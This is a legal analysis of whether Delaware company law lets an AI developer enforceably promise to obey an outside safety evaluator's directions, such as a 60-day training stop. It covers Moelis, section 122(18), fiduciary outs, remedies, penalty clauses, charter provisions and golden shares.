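Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a company to be "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless the statute or the company's charter, its founding document, provides otherwise. Courts treat this as a limit on what directors can promise. Judge J. Travis Laster reviews the cases in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024), an opinion of the Court of Chancery, which hears most of Delaware's company disputes.

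In *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), six stockholders who chose eight of a company's directors agreed that the eight would vote as a bloc. If fewer than seven agreed, an arbitrator would decide how all eight voted. The court held the arrangement invalid because it took away the directors' duty to use their own judgment "in a very substantial way", a test judges still apply.

The agreement in *Field v. Carlisle* (1949) is closer to an open-ended promise. A board agreed to issue shares in exchange for another company's shares, at a ratio that an appraiser would set later. The agreement set upper and lower limits on the ratio, much like a bounded clause, but the court still rejected it, objecting that the directors had bound the company before they saw the appraisal. The legislature later let boards rely on an outsider's figure in such deals, but it did not remove the general rule against delegating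 a board's central decisions.

Every contract restricts a board's future choices, but ordinary contracts are still lawful. The Delaware Supreme Court observed in 1996 that a company is less free to make bottles once it has chosen to make bricks. In another case, a company's contract with an outside investment manager was lawful partly because the company could cancel it at any time. An evaluator's contract with the same right to cancel would probably be lawful too, but the developer could cancel it on the day the evaluator ordered the 60-day stop.

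### The Moelis case

Ken Moelis founded an investment bank and took it public in 2014. The day before its shares began trading, the company signed an agreement that required the board to get his written consent for 18 kinds of action. These included borrowing more than $20 million, adopting a budget, paying a dividend, appointing or removing senior officers, and renaming the company. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023, when Moelis held about 40% of the votes.

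The company argued that if judges struck down this contract, they would have no principled way to uphold a supply agreement or a bank loan. Laster replied that courts can tell such agreements apart even without a sharp line between them. Under his two-step test, a court first asks whether the disputed term belongs to an internal governance arrangement or an ordinary commercial contract. A term in a commercial contract passes, but a governance term must then satisfy the *Abercrombie* test unless it is in the charter. Moelis's 18 consent rights, taken together, failed because with them in place "the Board is not really a board".

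Laster lists seven factors for the first step, none of them decisive. The table applies them to a contract that requires a developer to follow an evaluator's directions.

| Factor | The evaluator's contract | Looks more like |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in a particular section of company law | None | Commerce |
| Other party | An outside organisation, not a director, officer or stockholder | Commerce |
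| Control over how the company's own decision-makers may act | They must accept the evaluator's decision | Governance |
| Visible commercial exchange | Evaluation work in return for access, sometimes without payment | Unclear |
| Purpose of the control rights | The right to give directions is the main point | Governance |
| Usual remedy | Money, or a court order to stop | Depends on the drafting |
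| Duration and right to end it | A fixed year, or no exit | Depends on the drafting |

In the last two rows, the terms that make a promise more credible also make the contract look more like governance. This is true of a contract with no exit that a court would enforce by ordering the developer to stop. A one-year contract that requires only a payment for refusing looks more commercial, but it binds the developer less.

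A 60-day stop under a narrow one-year contract would probably survive a challenge under section 141(a). Laster found no decision striking down a term in a purely commercial agreement under that section. A term that is invalid in one context can also be valid in another. In *Wagner v. BRP Group* (2024), the Court of Chancery rejected a founder's veto over major transactions but said that a version of it "could well be valid in a commercial agreement". The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the judgment in May 2026, after changing the law on the consequences of such defects.

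A permanent duty to follow "every safety direction" is much riskier. If a court treated it as governance, the developer's stockholders could argue that hardly any decision matters more to an AI company than whether to train its next model. A court could strike down the duty even if it covered only part of what the board does. In 1998, the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a term that delayed one decision, on removing a takeover defence, for six months after a new board took office. A sixty-day stop is shorter and involves no takeover, but if the evaluator could order one stop after another, the total could easily exceed six months.

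Leo Strine made a respectable case for more leniency in *Sample v. Morgan* (2007). Then a judge of the same court, he upheld a company's promise not to issue shares for five years without an investor's consent. He argued that directors who could not limit their future freedom could not make "credible commitments" to anyone. In his view, courts should instead ask whether the directors had acted loyally when they signed. Laster considers the decision an outlier, but its reasoning would suit an evaluator well.

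A "follow or explain" term is the safest under any of these approaches because it leaves the decision with the board. Delaware courts have similarly let boards ask outsiders to recommend a price, as long as the directors make the final choice.

### The legislature's answer

Delaware's legislature responded to Laster's ruling within months, adding section 122(18) to the Delaware Code in 2024. The section lets a company make governance contracts with current or prospective stockholders "notwithstanding" section 141(a). The company can agree not to take specified actions, or to take them only with the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies". Such a term is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter, or if Delaware law would forbid it even in the charter.

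An evaluator that owns no shares does not fit this description. It could buy a share, but the contract must be with stockholders "in its or their capacity as such", and a court might doubt that an evaluator such as METR was giving safety orders in its capacity as the owner of one share. Owning shares of any real value would give the evaluator a reason to want the developer to make money.

The text seems to let a developer make the promise indirectly, by signing the contract with an existing investor and agreeing not to resume a stopped training run without the evaluator's consent. The "persons or bodies" whose consent is required "may include" directors and stockholders, which suggests that others may qualify too. The investor could then enforce the promise, and perhaps the evaluator could too if the contract gave it that right. But investors stand to lose from a stop, so the developer would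 need one that cared enough about safety to sue.

Sections 122(11) and 122(5) help less than section 122(18). Section 122(11) lets companies join undertakings that involve "delegation of control", but unlike section 122(18), it doesn't set aside section 141(a). Section 122(5) expressly applies section 141(a), where relevant, to agents empowered to act on a company's behalf. An evaluator that tells managers to stop is probably not such an agent, but one that holds the licence keys to the developer's chips and can halt the machines itself comes closer to being one.

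The new statute did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis case continued. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster because the pension fund had waited almost nine years to sue. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026), the court did not decide whether the consent rights were valid.

The court did decide what happens if such rights are invalid. Laster had treated them as void, so neither delay nor later approval could save them. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, explain that the Supreme Court instead asked whether the company had any lawful way to achieve the same result. Moelis could have put his rights in the charter, so they were only voidable. Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, describes a voidable act as effective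 until someone successfully challenges it.

This helps an evaluator somewhat. A developer could presumably put a duty to obey safety directions in its charter, so a contract imposing the same duty would probably be voidable at worst. The 60-day stop might be over before a stockholder won a final judgment against it. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) predicts that the ruling will make challenges like the pension fund's harder in practice. But delay in suing protects old contracts, and AI contracts are new, so a stockholder who disliked the promise could sue in its first year.

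The developer might challenge its own promise. In 1979, the trustees of a Delaware foundation persuaded the Court of Chancery to invalidate an agreement that some of them had signed about who would succeed them. A developer facing a stop that would cost it $600 million would have a strong reason to argue that its promise was also invalid. Outsiders would give the promise little weight if they learned that the developer's lawyers considered it invalid, whatever a court eventually decided.

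### When directors' duties require refusal

Directors owe their company duties of loyalty and care. A "fiduciary out" is a clause that lets them depart from a contract when those duties require it.

The most famous case is *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003). The board of NCS agreed to sell the company and to hold a stockholder vote on the sale, with no right to cancel if a better offer came. Two officers who held most of the votes also promised to support the deal, so approval was assured. Omnicare then offered more. A divided Delaware Supreme Court held that the deal was unenforceable, partly because the board should have bargained for a fiduciary out, a clause that would have let it cancel if its duties to stockholders required.

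The ruling drew heavy criticism, and its reach is limited. Directors have no general right to break a valid contract because circumstances have changed. In a 2017 case, Laster wrote that their fiduciary duties do not give them "Houdini-like powers" to escape such contracts. A developer that wanted a fiduciary out in a commercial contract with an evaluator would normally have to write one in.

A fiduciary out is a compatibility clause, because the developer must follow a direction only if it is compatible with its directors' duties. As with the other compatibility clauses, its strength depends on the standard and who applies it. If the directors could refuse whenever they believed in good faith that stopping was bad for the company, they would have to follow the 60-day stop only when they agreed with it.

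The settlement Laster approved in the Goosehead case has a stricter version. The insurance company's founders kept some consent rights, but the board can now act without their consent if it "reasonably" determines that this is "necessary to comply" with its duties. The board must normally give the founders notice and a hearing first, and they can ask a court to decide whether the board's determination was reasonable.

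If a clause lets the developer refuse a direction to stop only when refusing is "necessary" for its board to meet its duties, the exception is narrow. Suppose a careful board could defend stopping, because refusing would damage customers' trust, and could also defend carrying on. Its duties would permit either choice, so refusing would not be necessary and the developer would have to stop. If the clause said "advisable" instead, the developer could refuse.

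Drafters might want an independent lawyer to decide whether the directors' duties required them to refuse an evaluator's direction. Delaware courts have twice objected to terms of this kind, out of concern that the lawyer's judgment would replace the board's. In one case, a casino's board could not end a management contract without a lawyer's opinion that its duties required it. In the other, a company for sale could not talk to rival bidders without such an opinion. A contract may therefore not be able to give the directors' decision to someone else in advance, though a court can review that decision afterwards.

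Public benefit corporation status makes the promise easier to defend. Directors of such a company must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. They can therefore justify an expensive stop by pointing to the harm it might prevent, and would find it harder to claim that their duties required them to refuse. OpenAI's undertaking to California goes further and requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety questions.

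But the status does not suspend section 141(a) or give the public a right to sue. Only stockholders can bring a claim that the directors struck the wrong balance, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

### Too vague, or no promise at all

A promise that company law allows must also be valid as a contract. US courts refuse to enforce a promise that is too vague for them to tell whether it has been broken or what remedy to give. An open-ended promise can still pass this test, because the parties can leave a term for one of them to fill in later, as when a buyer orders "as many as I specify each month". Once the evaluator writes "stop this training run for 60 days", a judge can easily tell whether the developer obeyed. An order to "make the agents safe" would be much harder to enforce.

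An illusory promise is defective in a different way, because it leaves the person making it completely free not to perform. "The Developer shall follow any direction it chooses to follow" is illusory. A clause that lets the developer judge whether a direction is compatible with its competitive position is nearly illusory, although courts often uphold such clauses by requiring the judgment to be honest.

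That requirement comes from the duty of good faith that the law adds to every contract. Someone with discretion under a contract must not use that discretion arbitrarily or to deprive the other side of what it bargained for. For example, a developer could not claim that a stop was incompatible with its finances if its accounts showed that it could easily afford one, and an evaluator could not order a stop to help a developer it preferred.

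However, the duty of good faith does little to protect a developer from an evaluator's honest mistakes. An evaluator that sincerely misreads a test and orders 60 days has probably not breached it. Courts also use the duty mainly to fill gaps in contracts, so a developer would have little basis for a challenge if the contract expressly gave the evaluator "sole discretion". A right to written reasons and a fast appeal would protect the developer better.

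### An evaluator with nothing to lose

METR could sue over a broken promise because it would be a party to the contract. Customers, employees and people harmed by the developer's agents generally could not, unless the contract showed an intention to give them that right.

But METR would struggle to win any money. Contract damages compensate a plaintiff for its own loss, and METR loses almost nothing if a training run restarts on day 40, because the public bears the risk. In *Crispo v. Musk* (2023), which arose from Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, the Court of Chancery reasoned that a company could not enforce a term awarding it damages for its stockholders' losses. The legislature changed that rule for mergers in 2024, in the same act that created section 122(18), but the change does not help evaluators.

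The case for specific performance, a court order to carry out the promise, is stronger because damages would be of little use. Courts grant such an order when money would not be an adequate remedy, the contract is clear enough and the order would not be unfairly harsh. A direction to stop is easier to enforce this way, because judges can more easily forbid an activity than supervise one. For example, an order not to run a training job before 1 March needs little supervision, but an order to repair the monitoring could require months of expert evidence.

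The developer would argue that a $600 million loss is harsh when its engineers need only a week. A judge might give this argument weight if the evaluator's evidence looked weak. The Court of Chancery can hear an urgent request within days, but it might be unwilling to impose most of the stop before examining the merits.

### Payments, charters and a golden share

If the contract set a payment for refusing a direction, no one would have to prove a loss. Delaware courts enforce such a payment if the harm is hard to estimate and the amount is reasonable. In *Brazen v. Bell Atlantic* (1997), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a $550 million fee for abandoning a merger. That is more than the $450 million penalty that, in the earlier model, would make a developer in a close race obey the 60-day stop.

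However, the merger fee bore some relation to the other company's likely losses. Courts will not enforce a sum chosen mainly to frighten someone into performing, which is the purpose of the penalty in the model. A very large payment might also violate section 141(a) if the contract counts as governance, because it could leave directors with no real choice. In 2023, the Court of Chancery let stockholders challenge an employment contract under which the chief executive of Masimo, a medical technology company, could receive up to $1 billion if investors replaced a third of the board.

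Drafters could instead set a price for continuing to train, such as $7.5 million for each day of training during a 60-day stop. A developer that ignored the whole order would save $600 million but owe $450 million and lose trust worth $150 million, so it would gain nothing. One that restarted on day 40 would save $200 million but owe $150 million and lose the same $150 million of trust, so it would do better to wait. Courts look past labels, so they might still call the price a penalty. The money should go to someone other than the evaluator, which would otherwise profit from ordering stops that it expected the developer to refuse.

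With an escrow, the developer deposits the $450 million in advance with a neutral agent, who pays it out if an arbiter certifies that the developer has refused to comply. The developer could not avoid paying by running out of cash, and it would have to sue to get the money back, whereas without an escrow the recipient would have to sue to collect. If the developer could have earned 5% a year on the money, the deposit would cost it $22.5 million annually. A penalty that is unlawful would still be unlawful if paid from escrow.

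A charter provision can comply with section 141(a) because the section allows the charter to give directors' powers to other people. In 1966, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a charter that let a company's lawyer resolve deadlocks on its board. A developer's charter could similarly require the evaluator's consent before training resumes after a stop. Anyone can read a charter, and the board cannot amend this kind of term without a stockholder vote. An evaluator that exercised directors' powers might also owe duties to the company, which would make it answerable for careless orders, though mainly to the stockholders.

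The developer could also give the evaluator a special share. Under section 151(a) of the Delaware Code, a company can create classes of stock with their own voting powers and other rights. Laster suggested that the Moelis board could have issued the company's founder a single "golden share" carrying many of the rights he had tried to secure by contract. The terms of such a share become part of the charter. *Chancery Rejects Validity of “New Wave” Stockholder Agreement Terms* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) notes that such terms would then satisfy section 141(a), provided they did not override a mandatory rule of Delaware law.

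A share with no dividend or resale value would give the evaluator a vote on resuming training without a stake in the profits. It would also make the evaluator a stockholder, which could allow section 122(18) to cover a separate contract with the evaluator. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust similarly holds a special class of stock that lets it elect directors, although a large enough majority of the other stockholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent.

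The terms for redeeming the share would matter as much as the rights attached to it. If the board could redeem it at any time, the developer could buy it back on the first day of a stop. If nobody could ever redeem it, a careless evaluator would keep its veto permanently. As a compromise, the developer could be allowed to replace the holder for stated reasons, such as repeated orders that an arbiter had found baseless, but only after any current stop had ended.
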